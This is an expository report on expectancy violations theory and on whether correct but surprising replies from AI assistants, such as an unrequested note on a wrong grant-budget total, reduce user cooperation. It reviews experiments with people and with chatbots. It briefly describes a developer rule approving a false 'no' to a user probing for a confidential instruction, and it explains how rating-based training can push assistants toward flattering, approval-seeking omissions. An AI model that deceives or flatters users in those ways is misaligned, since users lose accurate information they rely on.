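# When Correct Behaviour by an AI Assistant Violates User Expectations and Reduces Cooperation

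## Correct behaviour, expectations and cooperation: what the question means

An AI assistant is a program that answers or carries out requests a user makes in ordinary language. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as one that plans and carries out actions on the user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. But correct behaviour can still surprise the user, as when the assistant refuses a request, contradicts a belief, or stops to ask a question when the user wanted a result. Some users accept this, while others trust the assistant less afterwards, ignore what it told them, or stop using it.

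For example, a user at a small charity is applying for a grant of at most $50,000. The user pastes in the budget section and asks the assistant to polish only the wording. The section lists $31,400 for staff, $9,800 for equipment, $6,250 for travel and $4,100 for evaluation, and gives the total as $49,550. The assistant improves the wording, leaves every figure unchanged, and adds a note below the text saying that the four lines add up to $51,550, which is $1,550 over the limit.

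The user did not ask anyone to check the sum. The note is still right, but "right" can mean several things here, and a note can easily be right in one sense but not in another.

### Three standards of correctness

Accuracy is the easiest standard to apply, since anyone with a calculator can check the sum. But it applies only to what the assistant asserts, and doesn't settle whether the assistant should have mentioned the error. An assistant that polished the prose without mentioning it would have made no false claim of its own, but the text it returned would still contain the false total.

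OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the developer's public description of how its models should behave, covers that choice in a section on overstepping that closely fits the budget case. When someone asks the assistant to transform a text, for example by translating or reformatting it, the assistant should change nothing else. In a chat, it may tell the user that a change is warranted. If a program will consume the output, it should follow the instruction without comment. OpenAI's example is a short piece of code meant to find the smallest number in a list. The code starts from zero, so it returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. The user asks only for type labels. The approved reply leaves the bug alone in both settings and mentions it, below the code, only in the chat.

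So the budget note follows the rule in the chat window. If the same request came through grant-management software that pastes back whatever the model returns, the note would be just as accurate but would break the rule, and it would probably end up in the application. Silently changing the total to $51,550 would break the rule in both settings, even though it would make the text more accurate.

A reply can be inaccurate and still be correct under the developer's rules, which can even require a falsehood. In the same edition, OpenAI prefers lying to revealing confidential information, and gives the example of a confidential instruction that bans a certain word. A user probing for the instruction asks for a yes or no answer on whether the assistant has recently seen the instruction's wording. The approved answer is "no". OpenAI adds that such prompts hardly ever come up in normal use.

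The third standard is ethical justification, which also considers people outside the conversation. Gabriel and colleagues hold that assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, under principles that a society could reach by fair deliberation. In the budget case, the note serves the interests of three parties. The user benefits from not losing the grant over its arithmetic, the funder from a true total, and rival applicants who cut their plans to fit under $50,000 from a limit that binds everyone.

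If the user replies that the reviewers never check and the total can stay, one could argue that the assistant has some obligation to the funder. OpenAI rules out one way of meeting that obligation, since its models must not act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI accepts that some people will disagree with the results in particular cases. It wants models to follow a chain of command, an order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, because a model that chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of the social good would put the company in the position of judging morality very broadly.

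The developer's rules also change. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the five values in the new edition is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The standard for correct behaviour therefore depends partly on what people expect, so the two are no longer fully separate. Rules also differ between companies. Anthropic trains its model Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

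Models also follow the rules imperfectly. When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. A reply that startles a user may therefore break the rules. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic presents publishing its rules as a partial remedy, because people can then tell intended behaviour from unintended. This helps a researcher who is classifying replies much more than it helps the charity worker, who has probably never opened the document.

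### What users expect

"I expected you at eight" can report a prediction or express a reproach. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, a philosopher's account of what sustains social norms, separates these two senses. An empirical expectation is the belief that enough of the relevant group follows a rule. A normative expectation is the belief that enough of the group thinks one *ought* to follow it, and may punish those who don't.

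For assistants, this gives predictive expectations (what the user thinks the assistant will do) and normative expectations (what the user thinks it ought to do). Bicchieri, however, would call the user's own view of what ought to happen a "personal normative belief", which she distinguishes from beliefs about what the group approves of. The two can differ, as in pluralistic ignorance, where each member of a group privately dislikes a norm but follows it because they mistake everyone else's conformity for approval. A survey that asks people whether an assistant should correct them measures personal beliefs, and may reveal little about what they think their colleagues would tolerate.

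The budget note violates the user's predictive expectation but not their normative one. Suppose the user has had the assistant polish text for weeks and has only ever received polished text. The note would surprise them, but they would readily agree that an editor who spots a wrong total should mention it. The reverse happens when a user expects the assistant to praise every draft, thinks it shouldn't, and receives praise where useful criticism was called for. Such flattery, known as sycophancy, meets the user's predictive expectation but violates their normative one.

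The two kinds of expectation can also merge over time. Bicchieri notes an ingrained human tendency to move from what is to what ought to be, so that people come to feel entitled to what usually happens. After an assistant has polished a user's text for a year without comment, the user could go from thinking "it doesn't comment on my figures" to thinking "it has no business commenting on my figures". If that happens, an accurate note that would have mildly surprised the user in the first week would feel like an intrusion by the fiftieth.

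Bicchieri's account also gives a reason to think that broken expectations could reduce cooperation. On this view, people follow a social norm on condition that they hold the relevant expectations, so their behaviour changes when those expectations change. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Learning that the other player always cooperates normally makes defecting more tempting. But when a norm of cooperation is in force, it makes cooperating the best reply, because defection brings sanctions. It is unclear how far this applies beyond human partners. An assistant can't shun a user or spread gossip, and the user may not think that anybody expects good conduct towards software.

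### Cooperation is what users do

From here on, cooperation means what users do with or for the assistant. The charity worker cooperates by correcting the total, supplying the payroll figures when the assistant asks which line to cut, or pasting in the next section of the application. The worker stops cooperating by closing the window and finishing the job elsewhere. In an experimental game, cooperation means choosing the option that benefits both players over the one that benefits only oneself.

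Researchers often measure satisfaction, stated trust and the intention to return because these attitudes are easier to collect than behaviour, but they can be misleading about whether someone cooperates. The charity worker might find the note irritating, give the reply two stars out of five, and fix the budget anyway. A different user might thank the assistant warmly and submit the wrong total. A person can say they trust an assistant while checking every figure it produces. People who say they intend to return are predicting their own behaviour, often a minute after the surprise, before they have any reason to go back or another tool available.

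Some evidence from research on norms supports this caution. Bicchieri reports that many studies in social psychology fail to find the expected correlation between people's personal normative beliefs and their behaviour, even for beliefs learned in childhood, such as those about honesty. Beliefs about what the group approves of correlate better with behaviour. Satisfaction with a chatbot is not a normative belief, so the finding applies only by analogy, but it gives some reason not to assume that satisfaction ratings predict how users behave.

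User behaviour can also be ambiguous. A user who stops replying may be offended or may have what they came for, and researchers can't always tell which from a log of the conversation. A comparison group that received a different reply to the same request is therefore useful. More cooperation isn't always better, because users may be following inaccurate advice. A drop in cooperation counts as a loss only where the assistant was correct by some stated standard.

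### Replies likely to surprise

Six kinds of correct reply seem especially likely to surprise users, because each puts something between the request and the result. Rules published by AI developers cover all six, and OpenAI gives worked examples of most.

Refusing is the clearest case. Suppose a developer has told a library assistant that it may output any book in full. When a reader asks for a children's story, the assistant declines because of the author's rights and offers a summary. The budget note is an example of correcting, as is the reply to a user who assumes the Earth is flat. The assistant states the scientific consensus, and if the user insists, it holds its position without pressing further. Disagreeing concerns a judgement more than a fact. For example, a user who is quitting tomorrow asks for a resignation letter, and the assistant, which has a record of the user's plan to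 save for a house, raises that plan before drafting anything.

An assistant may also admit uncertainty. If a user shares a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, it should ask for the name of the medicine rather than guess that it is ibuprofen. It may also ask before acting. When a user wants old promotional emails deleted, for example, the assistant may propose archiving them instead and showing a list before it unsubscribes from anything. But OpenAI treats needless questions as a fault. When a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to switch, rather than ask which Rochester the user means.

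Last, an assistant may disclose that it is a machine. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on Anthropic's document, reproduces the rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know. Unlike in the other five cases, the surprise is about who is speaking, and the advice itself can stay the same word for word.

### Why the question matters for training

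Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their replies. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score that predicts their choices. Training then shifts the assistant towards replies that score highly. A common formula for the prediction is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

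where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Suppose that 60 raters in 100 prefer the polished budget without the note, because it does what the user asked. A reward model that fits those choices gives the bare reply a score about 0.4 higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40). Nothing in that number records that the note was accurate or that it would have saved the application. With enough comparisons of this sort, the assistant learns to leave such notes out.

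Training depends on more than ratings. Developers can instruct raters to reward accuracy, and Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training. OpenAI's revised rules, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warn that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in the cases people did not foresee, where they need it most. The passage also warns against the opposite error, a model that privately decides what someone really wants. OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to overlooked information, point out that information, and leave the decision to the user. The budget note does this, but it risks a poor rating.

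The poor rating should worry a developer more if users then abandon the assistant than if they grumble and fix the total. Users who leave will miss the assistant's next correction, which gives the developer a reason to change how or when the assistant delivers such notes. If users fix the total despite their annoyance, the reply worked, and training on ratings penalises it anyway.

This report therefore needs evidence on three questions. The first is when a correct reply violates an expectation, since users may foresee many refusals and corrections. The second is when a violation reduces cooperation, rather than causing brief annoyance or even a pleasant surprise. The third is whether the result depends on how the user regards the communicator. Expectancy violations theory, which comes from research on human communication, predicts that it does. A user may welcome an unrequested note about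 the $1,550 from an assistant they find competent and likeable, but not the same note from one that got a figure wrong yesterday.

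## Expectancy violations theory and the experiments with people behind it

Expectancy violations theory started in the 1970s as an account of personal space, the distance people like to keep from others. The anthropologist Edward Hall had described four zones of distance among Americans, from intimate (up to 18 inches) to public (beyond 12 feet), and advised people to learn their partner's rules and follow them. Judee Burgoon, a communication scholar, accepted that people have firm expectations about distance but thought that breaking them sometimes works better than following them.

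In Burgoon's early model, the result depended on who broke the expectation. A rewarding person, such as an attractive one, could gain by stepping closer than expected, up to the "threat threshold", the distance at which closeness becomes uncomfortable. A person with the power to punish did best at the conventional distance or slightly beyond it. Burgoon (1978), in *A Communication Model of Personal Space Violations*, tested five hypotheses from the model and reported general support. Violations by rewarding communicators led to better outcomes than violations by punishing ones, and the relationship between distance and outcome was curved for both types.

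In his textbook chapter *Expectancy Violations Theory*, Em Griffin describes the early experiments less enthusiastically and tests the early model on his own responses to four students who approached him during a class break. Andre asked for a scholarship endorsement from less than a foot away, and Belinda asked for help with a term paper from two feet. Charlie suggested a game of water polo from seven feet, and Dawn invited him to lunch from across the room. Griffin expected students to stand between two and a half and six feet away, so all four surprised him. He said yes to Andre and Dawn and no to the other two. The model correctly predicted only his response to Belinda, a sarcastic student who came too close. It wrongly predicted that Andre would fail for crossing the threat threshold, that Charlie would benefit from hanging back, and that Dawn would lose by standing so far off.

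Burgoon kept revising the theory. She dropped the threat threshold after repeated experiments failed to find one. She had also held that violations arouse people physically and that this arousal leads to the later effects. She first redefined this arousal as a kind of mental alertness, then came to regard it as a side effect. She also widened the theory's range, applying it by the mid-1980s to gaze, touch, facial expression and posture, and later to what people say in marriages and across cultures.

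Aimee Miller-Ott and Lynne Kelly later applied the theory to phone use and found that most people consider it a violation when a friend uses a phone during an intimate conversation, but not when the two are just hanging out. Thomas, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Expecting Humans, Encountering Machines*, used the theory in 60 interviews about what news audiences in Australia and Germany expect of journalists who use generative AI.

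### From expectancy to response

The later version of the theory describes how an encounter proceeds from what someone expects to how they respond. Burgoon uses "expectancy" only for what people predict, not what they want. But social norms shape these predictions, so the predictive and normative expectations described in the previous section are hard to separate in practice.

Expectancies come from the communicator, the relationship and the context. Communicator factors include age, appearance, personality and usual style. Relationship factors include familiarity, liking and relative status. For example, Burgoon found that people expect those of lower status to keep their distance. Context includes the setting and the culture. Burgoon thinks that expectations have a similar structure in all cultures but that their content varies a great deal, so three feet can be too close in one country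 and too distant in another.

People allow some leeway around what they expect. Griffin would not have noticed a student standing at five feet instead of four. When conduct falls outside that range, the person notices, and their attention shifts from the topic to the violator and what the violation means. They then interpret the act and decide whether they like it. This judgement, called the violation valence, can be positive or negative, and strong or weak. It affects how much the person likes, believes and is persuaded by the violator.

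Burgoon conceded that the theory did not fully explain how often people return the behaviour they receive. She therefore developed interaction adaptation theory with Lesa Stern and Leesa Dillman. It compares a partner's behaviour with a combination of what a person needs, expects and desires. If the behaviour is better than this combination, the person tends to reciprocate or move towards it. If it is worse, they tend to pull away or compensate, as when someone leans back from an unwelcome touch. This extension is more relevant to cooperation than the original theory because it predicts what people do next as well as what they think of each other.

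The original theory also predicts an order of outcomes, which *Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations* (Lew and Walther, 2023) takes from Burgoon's work. For example, a colleague's comments on a draft may be warm or brusque, and the writer may have expected either.

| What the writer expected | What the colleague did | Type of outcome | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brusque comments | Warm comments | Positive violation | 1 (best) |
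| Warm comments | Warm comments | Positive confirmation | 2 |
| Brusque comments | Brusque comments | Negative confirmation | 3 |
| Warm comments | Brusque comments | Negative violation | 4 (worst) |

Surprise intensifies reactions to both pleasant and unpleasant conduct. When someone violates an expectation, in Judee and Michael Burgoon's words, "receivers overreact to the behaviors actually exhibited". People still respond better to warm comments than to brusque ones whatever they expected, and the expectation only changes by how much. To test the theory's distinctive claim, a researcher must therefore compare reactions to the same conduct under different expectations, because people might prefer pleasant conduct to unpleasant conduct even without the surprise. The theory's prediction about unpleasant conduct is also less secure than its prediction about pleasant conduct. When Burgoon,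 Bonito and colleagues (2016) tested the theory with on-screen agents in *Application of Expectancy Violations Theory*, negative violations (unexpected unpleasant conduct) did no more harm than negative confirmations (expected unpleasant conduct).

### When the communicator matters

Communicator reward valence is the sum of a person's good and bad attributes, as others see them, plus that person's power to reward or punish in future. Status, ability, good looks, and signs of liking, appreciation and trust raise it, while signs of disapproval lower it.

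In the summary that Griffin quotes, Burgoon writes that reward valence can be especially important when an act is ambiguous or has several meanings that are neither all good nor all bad. Other acts have a meaning and a value that most people agree on, and these have similar effects whoever performs them.

A clear insult is bad whether it comes from a friend or a stranger, and attentive conversation is good from either. Burgoon's research on marriage fits this. People who had more good talks with their partner than they expected were highly satisfied, while those who had about as many as they expected were only moderately satisfied. But an unexpected touch on the arm could mean warmth, dominance or sexual interest, so the person touched considers who did it and what else they have been doing. The touch seems friendly if the signals around it are warm, but it seems like another provocation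 if it comes from someone who has been hostile all afternoon.

Griffin adds that, other things being equal, the act counts for more than the person, but a very strong feeling about the person may matter more, as when a small sign of indifference from a potential romantic partner hurts badly. Griffin also notes that few nonverbal acts stay ambiguous in context, because a touch usually comes with a tone of voice, a facial expression and a posture. Text on a screen has none of these cues, although it can include an explicit statement of purpose.

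### What the experiments found

Burgoon and Jerold Hale directly tested the role of reward valence in 1988. According to *Nonverbal Behaviors and Social Rewards*, a summary of their experiment, they used friendship as the measure of reward, expecting people to find friends more rewarding than strangers. The 82 pairs, some friends and some strangers, held discussions. One person in each pair was a confederate, who followed the researchers' instructions to behave normally, to draw back and seem unreceptive, or to move closer and seem more involved than usual. The partner then rated the confederate's credibility and attractiveness, and what the behaviour conveyed about their relationship.

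Burgoon and Hale predicted that moving closer would raise the ratings of friends and lower those of strangers, and that drawing back would lower both. Drawing back lowered both, and partners took it to convey detachment, dissimilarity and dominance. But moving closer didn't raise friends' ratings and did little to lower strangers'. These two failed predictions were the ones in which the effect depended on who the communicator was. A weak contrast between friends and strangers can't easily explain the failure, because participants rated friends as more rewarding.

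A year later, Burgoon, Newton, Walther and Baesler published two experiments on conversational involvement, which people show through a combination of cues such as gaze, posture and animation. In the first, 51 pairs held a ten-minute interview and rated each other on several measures of reward valence. The researchers then randomly chose one member of each pair to act as a confederate, who became markedly more or less involved in a second interview. The other member had already seen how the confederate behaved in the first interview, so the change departed from that baseline. In the second experiment, 60 pairs had a longer problem-solving discussion, and the researchers varied the confederate's physical attractiveness, status and expertise.

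The changes in involvement were unexpected and distracting enough to count as violations. Participants interpreted high involvement as more affectionate, receptive and composed than normal, and low involvement as less so. Reward valence affected only one interpretation, how formal the behaviour seemed. Highly involved confederates were also more attractive, credible and persuasive than uninvolved ones, whatever their reward valence. This fits the rule that the communicator matters little when the meaning of an act is clear. Burgoon and Newton's *Applying a social meaning model to relational message interpretations of conversational involvement* gives further reason to think that the meaning of involvement is clear. Outside observers who each watched five two-minute video clips also took high involvement as a sign of greater intimacy.

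However, comparing high with low involvement doesn't show that surprise made a difference. An attentive partner may be more persuasive than a bored one, even to someone who expected the attention.

The experiments also depended on knowing which behaviours people expect, and in 1990 there was little data on this. Burgoon and Walther (1990), in *Nonverbal Expectancies and the Evaluative Consequences of Violations*, collected some by showing photographs to 622 respondents, who rated how appropriate, typical and desirable the behaviour was. Each photograph paired an attractive or unattractive person with a partner whom the researchers described as having the same, higher or lower status. The photographs covered seven kinds of touch and nine combinations of posture and distance.

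The ratings of typicality and appropriateness correspond roughly to predictive and normative expectations. Burgoon and Walther found that people expected and liked several of the behaviours, and that others were positive or negative violations. The person's attractiveness changed both which behaviours respondents expected and how they evaluated them, but gender and status had limited effects. Researchers can use these ratings to classify an act before seeing its consequences, but ratings of photographs don't measure how people react when someone touches them.

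Burgoon and Le Poire (1993), in *Effects of Communication Expectancies, Actual Communication, and Expectancy Disconfirmation*, came closer to isolating surprise by setting participants' expectations themselves. Before a problem-solving discussion, they led each participant to expect good or bad things of a partner, both as a person and as a communicator. The partner, a confederate, then acted either pleasant and involved or unpleasant and uninvolved. Participants evaluated the partner differently when the conduct contradicted their expectations than when it confirmed them, especially if they had started with a high opinion of the partner. Unpleasant conduct also made the partner seem less rewarding. Reward valence can therefore change during an encounter, and one bad surprise may affect how someone interprets the next ambiguous act.

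A later experiment, *The effects of expectancies and actual communication*, found a similar intensifying effect. Participants who expected unpleasant communication but met with high involvement reported the greatest desire for future interaction. Expectations also affected behaviour. With the female confederate, participants' own movements showed the most involvement when they expected her to be unpleasant, as if to compensate in advance. Such behavioural evidence is unusual in these experiments, where most outcomes are ratings. The desire for future interaction is also an attitude. Persuasion is the outcome closest to what this report calls cooperation.

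### Whether the theory can explain any result

Expectancy violations theory can seem unfalsifiable because it has so many variables. Whether a surprise goes well or badly, one can explain the result afterwards by how positive the act was or how rewarding the communicator was.

Griffin's four students show how easily this happens. The early model correctly predicted only one of his responses to them, but by the end of the chapter he scores the revised theory at four out of four on the same responses. Under the revised theory, the odd distances were ambiguous, so he relied on what he thought of each student. Andre was brilliant, and Dawn was warm and had called him her favourite teacher. Belinda was sarcastic, and Charlie seldom came to class. But Griffin knew his answers before he applied the revised theory, and a simpler rule, that teachers say yes to students they like, also fits all four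 cases without involving distance.

The charge is much weaker when researchers measure the expectancy, the value of the act and the regard for the communicator in advance, because the theory then rules out specific results. A clearly unpleasant surprise should not have a better effect than expected pleasant conduct, and a pleasant act should not have a worse effect because it was unexpected. The effect of an ambiguous act should depend on who performs it.

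The theory has also failed tests of this kind. Le Poire and Burgoon (1994), in *Two contrasting explanations of involvement violations*, had 92 undergraduates take part in practice medical interviews with confederates who showed different levels of involvement. Expectancy violations theory predicted that people would respond in kind to high involvement from a rewarding partner. The results contradicted both this theory and its competitor, discrepancy arousal theory, and Le Poire and Burgoon concluded that the two theories needed changes.

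*An empirical comparison of three theories of nonverbal immediacy exchange* (Andersen, Guerrero and colleagues, 1998) compared these two theories and a third, using pairs of opposite-sex friends. When one friend became much closer and more attentive, some of the partners' responses matched the change and some compensated for it. Andersen and colleagues found no unequivocal support for any of the three theories. Griffin interprets the same study as showing that Burgoon's theory did better than the others. Both can be true, because a theory can do better than the alternatives and still predict poorly. *Expectancy Violations Theory*, an outline of the current edition of the textbook A First Look at Communication Theory, suggests that the theory may now be more reliable than a long-range weather forecast.

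The general criticism that the theory can explain any result is wrong, because experiments have contradicted some of its predictions. The criticism is stronger against the rule that the communicator matters when an act's meaning is ambiguous. Reward valence made almost no difference in the 1989 experiments, which a researcher can explain by saying that involvement has a clear meaning, but if it had made a difference, the researcher could have said that involvement is ambiguous. To avoid this, a researcher would have to establish the ambiguity first, for example by describing the act to one group without saying who performed it. If people in that group disagree widely about what the act means, the theory predicts that the communicator will matter to a second group who experience it. Studies that don't test for ambiguity first can still report how people reacted, but they provide little support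 for the theory's explanation of those reactions.

### Two rival explanations

One rival to expectancy violations theory, which Lew and Walther call the communication scripts perspective, holds that good messages work whoever sends them. In this view, people judge a communicator by how well the messages fit a script, which is a standard sequence of actions for a familiar situation. In a shop, for example, the shop assistant asks what the customer needs, and the answer shapes what comes next. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued that people apply such scripts to computers without thinking. Other scholars think that people may also develop separate scripts for machines.

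Both accounts predict that people will like an attentive reply more than a careless one. Their predictions differ when people expect the attentive reply from one source but not from another. Lew and Walther's example is a reply that takes up details from earlier in the conversation, which people expect more from a human salesperson than from a chatbot. The scripts view predicts that such a reply will help both about equally, whereas the expectancy violations view predicts that the chatbot will get more credit because its reply is a pleasant surprise.

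The 1988 and 1989 experiments do little to show which of these views is right. Drawing back breaks the script for a friendly conversation as well as the partner's expectations, and high involvement fits the script well. The experiments that gave participants different expectations are better evidence for Burgoon, since scripts alone don't explain why the same conduct would have different effects.

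The other rival comes from consumer research, which explains a customer's satisfaction by comparing the performance they expected with the performance they got. A simple version is

satisfaction = a × E + b × (P − E),

where E is the expected performance, P is the performance the customer perceives, and a and b are positive weights. The first term allows for people's tendency to see what they expect to see. The second rewards a product that beats expectations and penalises one that falls short. Suppose that a is 0.2, b is 0.6, and performance is 5 on a seven-point scale. A customer who expected 3 ends up with a satisfaction of 1.8, and one who expected 6 ends up with 0.6. With weights like these, the same product pleases people more when they expected less.

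This resembles Burgoon's order of outcomes, and the two accounts often make the same predictions when everyone can tell good conduct from bad. They differ on the effect of a good reputation. In the consumer model, a good reputation raises E, so it can make the same performance more disappointing. In Burgoon's theory, it can do that too, but it also leads people to interpret an ambiguous act more favourably. The consumer model has no step for interpretation. It requires a value for P, and an unrequested correction has none until the user decides whether it is help or interference.

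### What the theory predicts for the budget note

Suppose again that the charity worker has received only polished text for weeks. The three sources of expectancy are the assistant's usual style, its role as a copy-editor, and a request that mentioned only the wording, and all three lead the worker to expect more polished text. The note about the total violates this expectation, and the worker's attention moves from the prose to the assistant and its reasons for mentioning the figures.

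At this point the worker could read the note as a useful catch, a sign that the assistant ignores instructions, or a mistake in the assistant's own arithmetic. The theory predicts that the reading they choose will depend on their regard for the assistant. A worker who finds it competent and likeable will see the note as help, and will probably add up the four lines and fix the total. If the assistant got a figure wrong yesterday, the worker will see the note as another error or a nuisance, and is more likely to skip it.

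Adding up the lines removes most of the ambiguity, because the worker can then see that the note was accurate and may have saved the application. The note is now a clearly positive violation, and the worker's regard for the communicator should matter less. The poorly regarded assistant could even gain more than the other one, since the worker expected less of it. But it gains only if the worker does the sum, and low regard makes that less likely. An assistant with a bad reputation could therefore be right repeatedly without recovering the user's trust.

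The wording could also make the meaning clear before any checking. If the note mocked the worker's arithmetic, it would plainly be an insult, and a good reputation would offer little protection. According to the order of outcomes, the insult might do more damage coming from the well-regarded assistant, because the worker would not have expected it.

Burgoon's theory and its two rivals make different predictions about a polite note. The scripts view predicts that both assistants will do equally well if the note raises the error as a good editor would. The consumer model, with weights like those above, predicts that the worker will be more satisfied with the poorly regarded assistant after seeing that the note is right. One experiment could test all three accounts by giving users the same note from assistants with different track records. It would have to record which users check the total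 as well as how they rate the assistant at the end, because on Burgoon's theory the assistant's reputation matters most before anyone has checked.

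## Experiments that test the theory with chatbots and on-screen agents

Chatbots make expectancy violations theory easier to test than human confederates do, because a researcher can show two groups exactly the same messages and tell only one group that the sender is a machine, an expert or a beginner. A confederate can't repeat a performance that precisely. But most of the experiments below either predate assistants built on large language models or used fixed scripts, so they are better evidence about how people react to surprise than about any current product. None of the experiments tests refusals or disagreement.

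### The same conduct under different expectations

In 2016, Burgoon and colleagues had people work through a decision with a human partner or an on-screen agent. They varied the agent's interface to confirm or violate expectations, and measured how people judged the agent, how much it influenced them and how much they remembered. People found agents that surprised them pleasantly more attractive as task partners than the other agents or the humans. They also felt more connected to and better understood by the agents they evaluated positively, and found them more dependable. The results fit the theory less well for unpleasant conduct, which, as the previous section noted, did no more harm when it was unexpected than when it was expected.

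Lew and Walther wanted to separate the effect of surprise from the effect of good conduct. They first asked 97 people what they expect in an online shop. On a seven-point scale, respondents expected more individual attention from a human salesperson (5.76) than from a chatbot (4.26), and slightly faster replies from the chatbot (5.63 against 5.17). Another 258 people then watched a scripted chat in which a customer who had moved to Singapore couldn't find shoes in size 10E. The representative's replies either referred to the city and the shoe size or were generic, and they arrived after 8 or 40 seconds. Participants read that the representative was either an employee or a chatbot.

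Replies that were both attentive and fast earned the best ratings for competence, trustworthiness and goodwill, whoever sent them. Their average for competence was 5.13, against about 4 for each of the other three combinations. The attentive chatbot did not score higher than the equally attentive human, although it should have if pleasant surprises raise ratings. The human did better only on social attraction (4.06 against 3.30), which includes whether the representative could be a friend, and this gap didn't depend on the replies. Lew and Walther concluded that the results favoured the scripts view, in which good messages work for any sender.

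The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of Burgoon's theory. Lew and Walther measured one group's expectations and had a different group rate the chats, and the raters were watching somebody else's conversation. The customer leaves without shoes in every version. The reply times followed human standards, so even the 8-second chatbot may have seemed slow. Lew and Walther also excluded another 115 recruits who could not correctly say afterwards whether the representative was human. The label was evidently easy to overlook, which would weaken any expectation that depended on it.

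A laboratory experiment in Karlsruhe gives some support to the other side. 202 people asked a chatbot about changing their mobile phone plan, and it replied either at once or after an average of 2.3 seconds. People who had never used a chatbot felt a stronger sense of human contact with the delayed one (3.80 against 3.12 on a seven-point scale), while those who had used one before felt it more with the instant one (4.25 against 3.74). The likely reason is that newcomers expect a chat partner to need time for typing, while experienced users know that chatbots don't. This is close to what the theory requires, since identical conduct had opposite effects on people with different histories. But experience was not randomly assigned, and experienced users may differ from newcomers in other ways. The delay also barely changed how willing either group was to use the chatbot (on average, 4.34 with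 the delay and 4.20 without it for newcomers, and 4.58 and 4.66 for experienced users).

Grimes, Schuetzler and Giboney (2021), in *Mental models and expectation violations in conversational AI interactions*, manipulated expectations directly. Their 175 participants chatted with a program that had either low or high conversational ability, and some believed it was a human. The main results are summarised in *Conversational Agents or Human Interaction?* (2021), from Grimes's business school, Bauer College. People evaluated the more capable program more favourably, which both rival accounts would predict. They also expected more if they thought they were chatting with a human, and violated expectations affected their evaluations more strongly than confirmed ones. Unpleasant surprises had less effect on people who had started with low expectations. Developers therefore have a practical reason,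 as well as ethical ones, to disclose early that an assistant is a machine, because users may then be more forgiving when it disappoints them.

More recent work gives less support to the idea that exceeding expectations brings an added benefit. Hong, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *I Am Not Your Typical Chatbot*, had 204 people talk with an improvising chatbot designed for open-ended conversation. People whose low expectations were confirmed were more satisfied with both the chatbot's usefulness and how enjoyable it was than people whose expectations it violated. A chatbot that did better than expected was no more enjoyable than one that performed as expected.

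### Labels and metaphors

Developers can choose how to describe a chatbot, though not what experience users already have with chatbots. In *When a Chatbot Disappoints You*, Rheu, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of one such description in a laboratory experiment on social support. They labelled a chatbot as an expert or a non-expert and had it give participants either generic feedback or feedback tailored to what they had said. When the feedback was generic, participants rated the "expert" chatbot lower than the "non-expert" and felt that it did less to validate their emotions. Tailored feedback helped under both labels.

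Rheu and colleagues found nearly the reverse of what Burgoon and colleagues had found eight years earlier. Unpleasant surprises did extra harm, and the non-expert that turned out to be attentive gained no clear benefit from the surprise. The two experiments used different agents and tasks, which may explain the conflict. Someone looking for emotional support may mind a careless reply from a supposed expert more than someone working through a decision exercise would. But a theory meant to cover both situations should predict which pattern will occur, and neither pattern fully matches Burgoon's order of outcomes.

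Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, described a travel-planning bot with metaphors instead of labels. They told four groups of participants that it was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional, and gave a fifth group no metaphor. Other people had already rated the metaphors for warmth and competence. The "bot" was one of five hired customer-service workers, who answered from a database of flights and hotels and didn't know which metaphor the participant had read. After excluding people who suspected the bot was human, they had 140 participants. In a separate experiment, 80 people read a metaphor but never used the bot.

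| Rating (1 to 5) | High-competence metaphors | Low-competence metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 3.10 | 2.41 |
| Usability, after the chat | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Intention to keep using it, after the chat | 3.42 | 4.25 |
| Wish to cooperate with it, after the chat | 3.69 | 4.39 |
| Interest in trying it, among people who never used it | 2.95 | 1.50 |
| Wish to cooperate with it, among people who never used it | 2.80 | 1.58 |

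People liked the same service more when they had expected less of it. Khadpe and colleagues explain this by contrast, and suggest that people forgive fewer mistakes in a system they expect to be competent. However, usability ratings rose during the chat under both kinds of metaphor. On this scale, even the "professional" exceeded expectations, though by less than the "toddler" did. The consumer model in the previous section predicts this result without requiring anyone to feel let down.

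The effect may also depend heavily on one metaphor, the toddler. In another experiment, with 120 participants, Khadpe and colleagues compared five warm metaphors of increasing competence. The intention to keep using the bot averaged 4.42 for the toddler and between 3.35 and 3.55 for the young student, the recent graduate and the trained professional. Only the toddler differed reliably from any other metaphor. The wish to cooperate was lowest for the middle schooler, at 3.52, rather than for the professional. Each metaphor had only about 20 participants, and the idea of a toddler booking flights is funny, so amusement may explain part of the result.

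The people who never used the bot had the opposite preference, and they matter just as much to a developer. Hardly anyone wanted to try a travel assistant modelled on a toddler. Presenting an assistant as less competent than it is may satisfy its users but put off many people who would have benefited from it. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that a developer could advertise competence and then lower expectations once the conversation starts, for example by having the agent say it is still learning.

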